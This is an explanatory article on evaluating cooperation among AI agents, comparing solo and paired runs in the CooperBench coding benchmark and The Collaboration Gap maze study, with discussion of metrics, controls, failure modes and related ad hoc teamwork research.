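# Evaluating cooperation among AI agents through solo and paired task runs

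## What solo and paired runs are, and which conditions to compare

To test whether AI agents can work together, researchers often compare a solo run, in which one agent attempts a whole task, with a paired run, in which two agents attempt the same task and must deliver a joint result. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a file editor or a terminal, so it can act on a task over many steps. Two studies made this comparison well known for language models. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had agents write code for one repository, and *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) had them find a way through a maze. In both, nearly every model did worse in pairs than alone. The meaning of such a drop depends a good deal on which solo run and which paired run one compares.

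### One small task, run both ways

One example from CooperBench involves Jinja, a template engine for the programming language Python. Jinja has a filter named `groupby` that gathers items into groups by some attribute, such as users by city. Suppose its maintainers want to add two parameters. The first, `case_sensitive`, will decide whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities; by default they should count as the same, because Jinja's sort filter already works that way. The second, `reverse`, will put the groups in descending order. Either parameter makes sense without the other, but both belong in the same function signature, the few lines of code that list what the function accepts. Git, the program that merges programmers' changes, reports a conflict when two people separately change the same block of lines.

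In the solo run, one agent gets both descriptions and writes both parameters. In the paired run, each agent gets one description and its own copy of the repository. The agents cannot see each other's files, but they can send each other text messages. When both have stopped, the test software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features on the merged code. The pair succeeds only if both sets of tests pass, so it fails if `reverse` works but `case_sensitive` does not. The solo agent must also pass both sets, so the strictness of the rule does not by itself put the pair at a disadvantage.

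The harness is all the software around the model: prompts, tools, message channel, step limits and the rule for submitting work. Khatua and colleagues built theirs on OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, and added a tool that places each message in the partner's next prompt. They capped each agent at 100 actions, and messages count toward that limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks and grades results. It adds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and its harness together. This matters more for pairs than for one agent because only the paired run has a message channel and instructions for using it. The CooperBench prompt, for example, tells each agent to name exact files and line numbers and to finish with a status message. A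 solo run and a paired run therefore always differ in more than the number of agents.

The record of a run, called its trajectory, contains the messages, the tool calls, the tool results, and the outcome. Anthropic distinguishes the outcome from what the agent wrote about it. An agent that books flights may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, one of the two Jinja agents may tell its partner that `reverse` is finished, but the tests on the merged code show whether it is.

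### Coordination, collaboration, cooperation

The literature uses "collaboration", "cooperation" and "coordination" loosely, but Khatua and colleagues give a short glossary that is worth adopting. Collaboration is work by two or more agents or humans towards a shared goal. Cooperation is collaboration in which one party may also help another with things outside its own original responsibility. Coordination is the capability to act and communicate in accordance with others.

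Both Jinja agents collaborate from the start because they work towards one merged filter. If the `reverse` agent also repairs a mistake in its partner's half, that is cooperation, which CooperBench permits because the agents may redivide the work however they like as long as the merged code passes. They need coordination to settle who edits the signature and what the default value will be. Two agents can collaborate in good faith and still coordinate badly, and researchers hope to detect this bad coordination by comparing a pair with a solo agent. Khatua and colleagues call the drop from solo to paired performance a "coordination gap", while Davidson and colleagues call it a "collaboration gap".

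### The conditions

At least seven set-ups can serve as one side of the comparison. The last column gives invented success rates for an imaginary set of 100 coding tasks like the one above.

| Condition | What happens in the Jinja task | What a researcher can learn | Invented rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo, all information together | One agent gets both descriptions in one document | Can this model do the task at all? | 50% |
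| Solo, information split | One agent gets the same facts in two documents and must combine them | How much does piecing the facts together cost? | 44% |
| Self-pairing | Two copies of one model get one document each | What does it cost to hold the facts in two agents that must exchange them? | 25% |
| Cross-pairing | Two different models get one document each | Does the result depend on the partner? | 31% |
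| Pair without messages | As in self-pairing, with the message channel off | What do the messages contribute? | 22% |
| Two solo runs, one result chosen | Two agents each do the whole task; a selector picks one result | What does a second attempt buy without any teamwork? | 66% |
| Solo with the pair's compute | One agent may spend as much as the two together | Is the difference a matter of resources? | 56% |

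The self-paired agents succeed on 25 tasks, but how far they trail the solo agent depends on the solo condition. They are 25 points behind the solo agent with all the information, 19 behind the solo agent with split information, 31 behind the solo agent with equal compute, and 41 behind the better of two solo runs. Any of these four figures could appear in a paper as the difference between solo and pair.

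Of the first figure, 6 points (from 50 to 44) come from working with scattered information, and a model that reads two documents badly would lose them even when working alone. The other 19 points arise only when a second agent holds half of the facts. To separate these effects, Davidson and colleagues included the split solo condition, in which a single agent saw two copies of a maze, each with roughly half of the cells hidden. In the Jinja task, splitting the information would probably lower the solo score only slightly, because each description can be read by itself, whereas half a maze is of little use without the other half.

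Going from a solo agent to two copies of the same model nearly isolates the capability to collaborate. Davidson and colleagues write that it effectively does so, but their two conditions also differ in procedure. The solo agent plans and submits a whole path, then gets a "critic" step in which it may correct its answer. The paired agents must agree on each move in turn, within 50 turns, and get no final review. Some of the drop in performance could come from the paired procedure, since having to commit to one move at a time would presumably hamper a solo agent too. A stricter control would give the solo agent the same move-by-move rule and no review.

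Cross-pairing adds the partner's identity as a variable, so its results need to be compared with both models' self-pairings. If a mixed pair scores 31% and the first model scores 25% with its own copy, the mixed pair looks like an improvement, but if the second model scores 40% with its own copy, the mixed pair only falls between the two. Cross-pairing also takes more runs. Six features form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, which gives 15 tasks for two copies of one model. With two different models there are 30, as Khatua and colleagues count them, because giving `case_sensitive` to the first model and `reverse` to the second is a different test from the opposite assignment. In a conversation, the number doubles in the same way because either model can speak first.

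Running a pair without messages is a useful control only if the agents could succeed that way. Two coding agents can, if their changes happen to fit together, so the 3-point difference between 22% and 25% is a fair estimate of how much the messages helped. But if two agents each have half of a maze and must agree on every move, they would always fail without messages, and the researcher would learn nothing from the control.

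The last two rows address the concern that a pair has more resources than a single agent. If each agent may take 100 actions, a pair may take 200. One remedy is to let the solo agent use the same total resources as the pair (a later section covers how to count them). The other is to let two agents attempt the whole task separately and keep one result. The usual measure for the second case is pass@k, which Anthropic describes as the likelihood of at least one correct solution in k attempts. If the solo agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, two independent attempts would include a success 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time. Real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time on half of them and 20% of the time on the rest. The average is still 50%, but the two-attempt figure is (96% + 36%) / 2 = 66%, the number in the table. This figure is a ceiling because it assumes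 a selector that always recognises the correct result when there is one.

### Points and percent

Write S for the solo success rate and P for the paired success rate on the same tasks. The coordination gap is

G = S − P,

and the relative gap is

R = (S − P) / S.

With S = 50% and P = 25%, the gap is 25 percentage points, because the pair completes 25 fewer tasks out of every 100 than the solo agent. The relative gap is 25 / 50, or 50%, because the pair's success rate is half the solo agent's. Reporting a success rate as "25% lower" is ambiguous if the writer doesn't name the base. Starting from 50%, it could mean 25% (a drop of 25 percentage points) or 37.5% (a drop of a quarter of the solo rate).

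The two measures can also rank models differently. Khatua and colleagues compare a model that falls from 50% to 30% with one that falls from 80% to 60%. Both lose 20 points, but the first loses 40% of its solo performance and the second loses 25%. Khatua and colleagues therefore report retention, the share of solo performance that remains in the pair. With simple success rates this is P / S, or 1 − R, but they plot success against task difficulty for each condition and divide the area under the paired curve by the area under the solo curve.

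Neither measure is safe for weak models. A model that solves 10% of tasks alone cannot lose more than 10 points, so its absolute gap will look small however badly its copies work together. Its relative gap, on the other hand, swings wildly. A fall from 4 successes to 2 in 100 tasks is a relative gap of 50 percent, the same as a fall from 50 to 25, and two lucky runs would erase it. The sensible practice is to print S and P themselves, say which solo condition S comes from, and let readers do the subtraction. (A pair that outperforms the solo agent has a negative gap. Nothing in the definition rules that out.)

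### Where the method comes from

Researchers were testing agents with unfamiliar partners well before language models could use tools. In 2010 Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged researchers to build an agent that could work well with teammates it had never met. Their example was pick-up soccer, in which a good player joins strangers, perhaps without a common language, and soon finds a useful position. They also proposed a test that compares two individual agents by the scores of the teams they join. An evaluator picks a team that is competent at a task, removes one member at random, and records the team's score with the first candidate in the empty place, then with the second. After many tasks and teams, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate.

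The field that grew from this, ad hoc teamwork, studies how to design "agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination" (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, 2022). *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over the teammates, and teammates that behave collaboratively. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Davidson and colleagues call this work the closest in concept to their own. It fits self-pairing less well, because two copies of one model have never exchanged a message before the run but share all their training, so they have much more in common than strangers do.

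Evidence from cooperative games shows that such sharing matters. In the card game Hanabi, two to five players try to build five stacks of cards in order, and each player sees everyone's hand except their own. They can tell one another about cards only through a limited supply of hints, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content, and what they read into it depends on convention. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed testing agents both in self-play, with partners that follow the same learned policy, and in ad hoc teams. The learning agents they tested played reasonably well in self-play but were brittle in ad hoc teams. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives the likely reason, which is that many excellent styles of play are incompatible with one another.

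Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found much the same in a simple environment based on Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies. But when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. A study with real people showed the same pattern less strongly. Researchers still use this test. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played Overcooked with agents from six training methods.

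These experiments mostly compare one partner with another, as in the self-pairing and cross-pairing rows of the table above. The solo rows are a newer addition. Hanabi has no one-player form, so a researcher cannot tell from a low score alone whether the agents played poorly or worked together poorly. Davidson and colleagues make this objection to collaboration benchmarks whose tasks only a team can complete. They chose mazes partly because one agent can also solve a maze alone.

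## Dividing the information: two agents in one maze

People have no standard way to describe a maze, so two people discussing one must first agree on how to describe it. One might count rows and columns while the other describes shapes. Psychologists used mazes to study human conversation in the 1980s and 1990s, and *The Collaboration Gap* applies the same idea to language models.

### The maze and its rules

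The main experiments use 6×6 grids. About 30% of the cells are walls, and the average route from start to goal has 7 to 9 steps. Software draws each grid in plain text, with one symbol each for the start, the goal, open path and wall. It then makes two copies, one for each agent, and replaces roughly half of the cells in each with question marks, so that the two copies together show the whole maze.

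The agents move one cell at a time, and only when both agree on the move. Stepping into a wall ends the game. The agreement rule keeps one agent from ruining the run on its own, and the one-step rule forces the agents to talk at least a little. They may write whatever they like, but they must write "ACTI!" when they reach the goal. A system prompt tells each agent that its partner is another agent and that the "user" only forwards messages, because models tend to be too agreeable with users.

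Free conversation is harder to score because no simple program can extract the route. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, therefore reads the transcript and lists the moves that both agents accepted. Software interprets this route under many conventions (counting from 0 or 1, rows first or columns first) and keeps the interpretation most favourable to the agents. Each model played 100 runs with a copy of itself, with at most 50 turns per run. Mixed pairs played at least 50 runs.

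These pairs should be compared with the split solo run from the previous section, in which one agent gets both half-maps, because about a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps than with one full map, even when working alone. The mazes are small because above 6×6, most models do much worse when they must combine two half-maps alone, which leaves little room to detect a further drop when they work in pairs.

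Even with this control, one difference remains besides the procedural ones in the previous section. The solo agent sees both grids, while a paired agent knows its partner's grid only from the partner's description. A model that is bad at describing grids will lose points in a pair even if it does everything else right.

### Credit for getting part of the way

Most of the published scores are weighted outcomes, which give credit for partial progress. Let a be the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b the distance that remains from the last valid position. The weighted outcome is

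W = (a − b) / a.

Suppose the shortest route has 8 steps, and the pair takes 5 correct steps before it walks into a wall. Three steps remain, so W = (8 − 3) / 8 = 0.625. A pair that reaches the goal gets 1, a pair that never leaves the start gets 0, and a pair that wanders off to a cell 10 steps from the goal gets −0.25. (The November 2025 version of *The Collaboration Gap* swaps the descriptions of a and b, and the 2026 conference version corrects them.)

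Weighted outcomes are easy to misread as success rates. The table gives both for ten of the models, each paired with a copy of itself.

| Model | Weighted outcome | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
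| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 4% |

Someone who sees 0.39 for GPT-4.1-mini might think that its pairs solved about two mazes in five, but they solved one in a hundred.

### Results for 32 models

With the full map, half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze alone. Almost all of them did reliably worse when paired with copies of themselves. Long conversations are an unlikely cause, since most ended within 20 to 40 short messages and failed runs rarely hit the limit of 50 turns. Larger models and "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, generally did better. There were exceptions, such as xAI's Grok-3, which scored only 0.41 with its own copy, far below the smaller Grok-3-mini.

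Distilled models, which developers train to reproduce the behaviour of a larger model, lost the most. Pairs of GPT-5 solved 97% of the mazes, and pairs of GPT-5-nano solved 5%. Pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74%, and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 4%. Davidson and colleagues suggest that distillation may lose some of what a model needs for collaboration. This is plausible, but distilled models are also smaller, so either distillation or size could explain the lower scores. Grok-3-mini, which is small but reportedly not distilled, fits their suggestion, but GPT-5-mini is distilled and its pairs still solved 67%. The researchers relied on public information about which models were distilled and marked several entries as doubtful.

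GPT-5 is the important exception to the general result. It had almost no gap between solo and paired performance on 6×6 mazes, and only a very small one on 8×8 and 10×10 mazes. Its few recorded failures on the small mazes occurred because the scoring software did not recognise a notation GPT-5 chose ("r1c2" for row 1, column 2).

### How two agents talk themselves into a wall

Grounding is how speakers make sure that they understand each other's words in the same way. In *The Collaboration Gap*, a conversation between two copies of Grok-3 goes wrong over a single pair of numbers. Both agents start in the top-left cell, (1, 1). Agent 1 can see that the cell to the right is open, and agent 2 can see that the cell below is a wall, so between them they know which way to go.

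| Cell | Content | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | Open path | Sees the path, calls the cell (1, 2) | Cannot see it, calls the cell (2, 1) |
| Below the start | Wall | Cannot see it, calls the cell (2, 1) | Sees the wall, calls the cell (1, 2) |

Agent 1 writes coordinates with the row first but doesn't say so. It proposes a move right to (1, 2) and wrongly lists (2, 1) as open, although its map hides that cell. Agent 2 writes the column first. It finds a wall at what it calls (1, 2), rejects the move, and suggests going down to (2, 1), which agent 1 has just described as open. Agent 1 then abandons its correct observation, accepts that (1, 2) is a wall, and calls the move down viable, though that move leads into the wall. The start and goal coordinates didn't reveal the mismatch, because (1, 1) and (5, 5) are the same in either order.

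The words "row first" would have cleared up the confusion over (1, 2), though not agent 1's false report. Agent 1 could also have caught the problem by comparing the maps. Two maps of the same maze cannot contradict each other unless someone has misread or mislabelled a cell. Grok-3-mini caught an error this way in a run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Gemini claimed that a cell was a wall, Grok-3-mini pointed out that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed it as open. Gemini checked its map, admitted the mistake and agreed to the move.

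The stronger models try to prevent such confusion at the start. OpenAI's o3 opens with a list of every cell on its map, states that row 0, column 0 is the top left, and asks what its partner sees in the two cells next to the start. GPT-4.1-mini reports only those two cells and asks what its partner sees. Many small models never share their maps and instead ask for information as they go.

To measure how much this matters, Davidson and colleagues had language models annotate 50 runs from each of 53 pairings. In the grounding score, each agent earns one point for aligning on start and goal, one for sharing its map and one for trying to merge the maps. The pair earns up to 2 more points for merging early, and the total is divided by 8. If both agents align and share, but only one tries to merge and the merging is gradual, the score is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 0.75. Across the pairings, the correlation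 between this score and the weighted outcome was 0.69.

Runs in which agents planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, against 0.47 for runs in which they moved one cell at a time without planning ahead. But planning ahead brought no measurable benefit when the grounding score was zero. At a perfect grounding score, the statistical model estimates a benefit of about 0.24. This makes sense, since an agent that knows only half of the maze can plan a long route only by guessing. The evidence is observational, however. Stronger models ground more and also do most other things better, and the analysis adjusts for strength with only three broad tiers that the researchers themselves assigned.

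### Who speaks first

When two different models share a maze, the result depends on which one goes first. The weighted outcome is 0.77 when o3 goes first and GPT-4.1-mini second, and 0.62 when the order is reversed. Both figures lie between those for o3 paired with itself (0.88) and GPT-4.1-mini paired with itself (0.39). The mixed pair solves 52% of mazes with o3 first and 31% with GPT-4.1-mini first. Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1 show a similar effect, scoring 0.82 when Grok-3-mini goes first and 0.66 when GPT-4.1 does.

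Surprisingly, o3 does not do better when it speaks second, even though it can veto any move. In the transcripts, the second speaker appears to imitate the first. In one run, GPT-4.1-mini opens by proposing a step to the right "to reveal more of the maze", although moving reveals nothing in this game. o3 agrees, describes a few nearby cells, and proposes another step to the right. It names a coordinate system but does not lay out its whole map the way it does when it speaks first. Likewise, when o3 opens with a full grid, GPT-4.1-mini adopts its coordinates and reports its own cells in the same form.

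Pairing with a stronger model doesn't always help, and a model's score with its own copy is an imperfect guide to how good a partner it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.84 with its own copy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.76. But when each goes first in a pair with the weak Flash-Lite, the pair with Pro scores 0.54 and the pair with Flash scores 0.71. Pro writes short messages that apparently work for its own copy but not for Flash-Lite. GPT-4.1-mini and Flash-Lite do worse together, whichever goes first, than each does with its own copy.

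Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic, shows the opposite pattern. It scores 0.48 with its own copy but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Flash opens. That is higher than Flash's own 0.76, though the difference is within the margin of error. Two copies of Sonnet sometimes got stuck asking each other to confirm the last move. Sometimes they explored separately, which the scoring software could not follow and counted as failure, so part of Sonnet's low score with itself comes from the scoring method.

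### Relay inference

The order effect suggested a cheaper way to use a strong model. Suppose a company's agent must work with an agent from another company, which has chosen a cheap, weak model. The first company could save money by using a strong model for the opening and then switching to a weak one. Davidson and colleagues call this relay inference. They took conversations between o3 and a weak model, kept the first 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns, and had a second copy of the weak model take over from o3.

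With two frozen turns, o3 contributes only the opening message. That message alone substantially improved the results for both weak models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At that point o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so it couldn't have dictated the whole route.

The researchers also tried the reverse, in which two weak agents begin and o3 later takes over from one of them. This helped less the longer the weak agents had been talking, and the first version of *The Collaboration Gap* notes that o3 struggled to recover after four turns. The researchers think o3 was probably imitating the poor style of the earlier messages. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that a step into a wall is final, so some of the runs o3 inherited may already have been lost. A fairer test of imitation would let o3 take over only when the goal could still be reached.

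Opening with a message from o3 may help mainly because it turns the paired task back into something close to the solo task. When o3 lists every cell on its map, the weak agent that reads the message has both halves of the maze, much like the solo agent with two half-maps. That would still be useful to know, since it would mean that much of the weakness of small models comes from failing to share their full map at the start of the conversation.

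### Is collaboration a separate capability?

*The Collaboration Gap* concludes that effective collaboration is "a distinct axis of capability". Its first version added that current training strategies "fail to capture" it, which the conference version softened to "insufficiently capture". The best evidence for a separate capability is that models with similar solo results can perform very differently in pairs. Both o3 and GPT-4.1-mini can solve these mazes alone, but when each is paired with a copy of itself, o3 solves 66% and GPT-4.1-mini solves 1%. The odd case of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite also supports this conclusion, because if ability were a single scale, the stronger model should also be the better partner.

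But a small maze is so easy for a solo agent that it can hide differences between models. Over eight steps with no chance to recover, a model that keeps track of the maze correctly 98% of the time at each step would get through 0.98⁸ = 85% of the time, and one that manages 90% would get through 0.90⁸ = 43% of the time. Both could look nearly perfect alone, where an agent plans the whole route at once and then reviews it, so a large difference between two models in pairs could come from ordinary reliability. Results on larger mazes give this explanation some support. Alone with two half-maps, most models drop sharply above 6×6, but o3 and GPT-5 perform remarkably well up to 12×12, and they are also among the best in pairs. A better test of whether cooperation is a separate ability would compare models that do equally well on hard solo mazes and see whether they still differ in pairs.

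The prompts are another weak point. Every model got the same instructions, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that other wording might have suited some models better. Cohere's Command A sometimes wrote the completion phrase before it had reached the goal. The prompt also says that the game is timed and tells the agents to "hurry up". Solo agents got the same line, but it could do more harm in a pair, where success depends on taking the time to describe a map. The study did not test a prompt that tells both agents to begin by sending their whole map, row first. If this closed most of the gap, it would mean that the models have the capability but fail to use it unprompted. The researchers deliberately avoided such guidance because they wanted to know how agents from different developers would manage without an agreed protocol, so their results are better evidence of that than of what the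 models are able to do.

Mazes are also artificial. Davidson and colleagues conjecture that the gap is wider in real work, where there is more to agree on. It could instead be narrower in coding, where agents start with much of the common notation that the maze agents lack. Two programmers who refer to line 40 of a file, for example, mean the same line. CooperBench, the subject of the next section, tests pairs on real code.

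### A test with newer models

All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 had already nearly closed the gap. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the original experiment with the largest newer models. The closest is *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, in which Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave half-hidden 6×6 mazes to pairs of GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of these mazes alone with the full map, but paired copies of it solved almost none when they could send each other full responses. Paired copies of GPT-4.1-mini also solved almost none under that condition.

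So small models still show the drop, but its size is hard to compare with the earlier results. These agents exchange a fixed number of messages, and the last speaker's choice becomes the answer. Each maze has a single solution and counts as solved only if every move is right, and the agents may use at most 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning. The solo agent also had the full map rather than two half-maps, so some of the loss may come from combining the maps.

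Shi and colleagues mainly wanted to know what agents should tell each other when they can't send everything. They use a small mathematical example to show why proposing moves, as GPT-4.1-mini does when it opens the conversation, can waste information. Suppose one agent has evidence that shifts the probability of an answer by 0.20 in one direction. Its partner has information that adds or subtracts 0.15, and a further clue, which requires knowledge from both, adds or subtracts 0.10. If the agents exchange only their preferred answers, the partner always repeats the first agent's answer, because 0.15 can't outweigh 0.20. In a quarter of cases, the partner's information and the shared clue both point the other way and the correct answer flips (0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = −0.05). Neither agent finds this out by exchanging answers, but they would if they exchanged exact probabilities.

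In the mazes, however, three of the four models did no better when asked to state probabilities than when asked to name a move. The stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that moves an agent gave a 70% chance were not right 70% of the time. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 mazes to correct these probabilities before the partner received them, and average success at least doubled after four rounds of messages.

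Some of that gain has little to do with communication. The start is always at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, so the correct move is right or down 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced every preference for "up" or "left" with an even split between "right" and "down" did about as well as the trained network for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5. The same bias may have inflated the weighted outcomes in the original experiment, whose printed examples also run from the upper left towards the lower right. Two agents that share no information and head that way would often earn partial credit, which would help explain how GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39 while solving 1% of its mazes.

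## Dividing the work: two coding agents in one repository

Unlike the maze agents, coding agents don't have to agree on a notation first. Khatua and colleagues still found a large gap between solo and paired runs in CooperBench, published in January 2026. By May, with a newer model and a different harness, the gap had shrunk to a few points, and one kind of pair did better than the solo agent.

### 652 pairs of features

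CooperBench draws on 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Khatua and colleagues took 34 real changes to these libraries, rewrote each as a self-contained feature description, and added other features that someone might want at the same time. The resulting 34 pools contain 199 features in total, and every pair of features within a pool is a task. The features are small, with reference solutions that change an average of 52 lines in one or two files. A difficulty-estimation model estimated that half of the features would take a programmer 15 minutes to an hour, and most of the rest one to four hours.

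The two features in a task are always compatible. The researchers checked this by writing one joint solution for each pool and confirming that it passed every test. But the features usually change the same code, and in 77.3% of tasks the researchers' separate solutions conflict. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features, so two libraries with large pools, Jinja and Click, supply 250 of the 652 tasks and strongly affect the overall results.

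When both agents have stopped, the harness tries up to three ways of merging their work. It starts with git's ordinary merge. If the result does not pass the tests, it tries a union merge, which keeps both agents' versions of any disputed lines. This works well if each agent has added a separate function at the same spot, but badly if both have rewritten the same line. As a last resort, the harness passes the remaining conflicts to a small language model, which Khatua and colleagues trained to fix only trivial ones, such as differences in indentation, so that it wouldn't do the agents' work for them.

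### How large is the drop?

The paper gives two figures for the drop. Its introduction reports that pairs of GPT-5 and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeed on 25% of tasks, about 50% lower than one agent alone. Its abstract reports that agents do 30% worse on average when they work together. The table divides the counts in the paper's appendix by 652.

| Model | Solo | Paired | Drop in points | Relative drop |
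|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 27% |
| All five together | 31.9% | 17.1% | 14.8 | 46% |

"About half" is a slightly generous rounding for the two best models. The 30% is harder to explain. It can't mean percentage points, because no model lost more than 22. It is also too small to be a relative drop, because the five models together lost 46% of their solo successes, or 41% by the researchers' difficulty-adjusted measure. In the conference version, Khatua and colleagues changed the wording to "at least 30%", which is consistent with these averages.

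The gap is widest on tasks of medium difficulty. The researchers suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination on easy tasks but cannot coordinate effectively as the work gets harder. However, they measure difficulty by how many of the models solve a task alone, so solo agents almost never solve the hardest tasks, and a pair can hardly do worse. The narrow gap on easy tasks is more informative, because solo agents do well on them and a pair could do much worse.

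### Messages prevented conflicts that software could repair

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, split roughly equally among plans, questions and status updates. To test the effect of messaging, Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs with the message channel off. The table shows the success rate with only git's ordinary merge and the rate after all three kinds of merge.

| Model | Git only, no messages | Git only, with messages | All merges, no messages | All merges, with messages |
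|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Average of five models | 8.6% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 17.1% |

With git alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate by 6.5 points, a relative increase of nearly half. The union merge added 12.8 points for the silent pairs but only 6.2 for the pairs that talked, which eliminated the difference. So GPT-5's messages helped, but mainly with conflicts that simple software could repair anyway. A company that merges its agents' work with plain git would have more reason to let them talk than the headline result suggests.

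The researchers explain the lack of improvement by distinguishing spatial from semantic coordination. Spatial coordination means agreeing on who edits which lines, and the agents were fairly good at it. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents also mentioned specific line numbers more often in runs without conflicts (32.6 times on average, compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts). These are correlations, and early planning may be more common in easier runs, but the difference held in seven of eight difficulty bands.

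Semantic coordination means agreeing on what the code should do. The Jinja task from the first section shows how it can fail even when spatial coordination goes well. The two agents exchanged 10 messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about files, line ranges and whose parameter would come first. To avoid a conflict, the agent responsible for `reverse` put both parameters in its version of the function signature. It then reported the default for `case_sensitive` as True. Its partner knew the correct default was False and could have said so in one sentence, but it didn't notice the discrepancy, and the pair failed.

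### Three kinds of failure

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed paired runs and assigned each one a main cause. They attributed 42% to expectation, 32% to commitment and 26% to communication. (They also had GPT-5 label the visible symptoms in all failed runs. The section on human review discusses how far one can trust such labels.)

In an expectation failure, an agent knows what its partner is doing but acts as though it didn't. In one run, agents A and B were adding text patterns to a library. A was responsible for a pattern, written with curly braces around it, that recognises a type of identifier called a GUID. A warned B that they would get a merge conflict if B also added the GUID pattern and the section header above it. B replied that it would add the complete section, including the header, A's GUID pattern and B's own pattern for another format. The merged code kept B's version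 of the GUID pattern, which had no braces, and A's tests failed.

A commitment failure occurs when an agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent said it would add two parameters, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, to a constructor, the function that sets up a new object. It later reported, with a tick and a line number, that both were there. The merged constructor had only the first, and the tests that used the second failed. The partner couldn't check the report because it couldn't open the other agent's files. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should paste the finished signature into the message, which would at least give the partner something specific to compare with its own code.

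Communication failures can be simple. In one run, an agent trying to resolve a conflict asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" Its partner never replied, and the two kept working from different assumptions.

Successful pairs tended to be more explicit. They divided a file by line range, confirmed with each other who would do what, or settled a disagreement by having one agent propose fully specified options for the other to choose from. Khatua and colleagues rarely saw this, but they take it as a sign that the models can coordinate but don't do so reliably.

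These percentages describe what went wrong between the agents, which isn't always why the pair failed. Across the five models, paired runs failed 2,701 times, and the same models succeeded alone 1,040 times. So at least six in ten failed pairs were attempting tasks that their model had also failed alone. A typical failed run may well contain an unanswered question or a broken promise, but fixing that might not have saved the run. A better sample would include only tasks that the solo agent had solved.

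The researchers also propose a deeper cause, which they call the trust paradox. Models learn in training to be wary of claims they cannot check, but an agent working on a separate copy of the code constantly has to rely on its partner's claims. This might explain why agents ignore what their partners tell them. It doesn't fit the constructor and Jinja cases well, where the agents believed each other too readily.

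### What the gap consists of

Only the pair has to work with divided information and merge its changes, so the 20-point gap for GPT-5 reflects both of these difficulties as well as any lack of skill at coordination.

In the conference version, Khatua and colleagues add two results to show that the gap is more than the overhead of splitting the work. The first is that the best models still fail about half the time on tasks where each agent can implement its own feature alone. This makes lack of coding ability an unlikely explanation, but some of these failures could still be chance. An agent that gets its feature right in 80% of attempts will probably pass the solo check, but two such agents will both succeed only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, even if they never interfere with each other.

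The other result is stronger. Pairs of human programmers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, compared with 3 out of 10 for the agents, so pairs can clearly succeed despite separate workspaces and a final merge. But the humans may also be better programmers than the agents. Separating the effect of skill from that of cooperation would require knowing how the same people do alone.

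*The Specification Gap* (2026) comes closest to dividing such a gap into its parts. It compares one agent that writes a whole class (a unit of code that bundles data with functions) with two agents that write parts of it separately. The single agent also sees the class's constructor, which the split agents don't. The researchers varied these two differences independently and attribute 15.7 to 19.8 points to coordination and 11.2 to 15.3 points to the missing constructor. These are ranges because the size of each effect depends on whether the other is present. The total is 31 points either way (15.7 + 15.3 or 19.8 + 11.2), so missing information accounts for between a third and a half of the gap. The coordination part still includes the points lost in combining the two agents' code.

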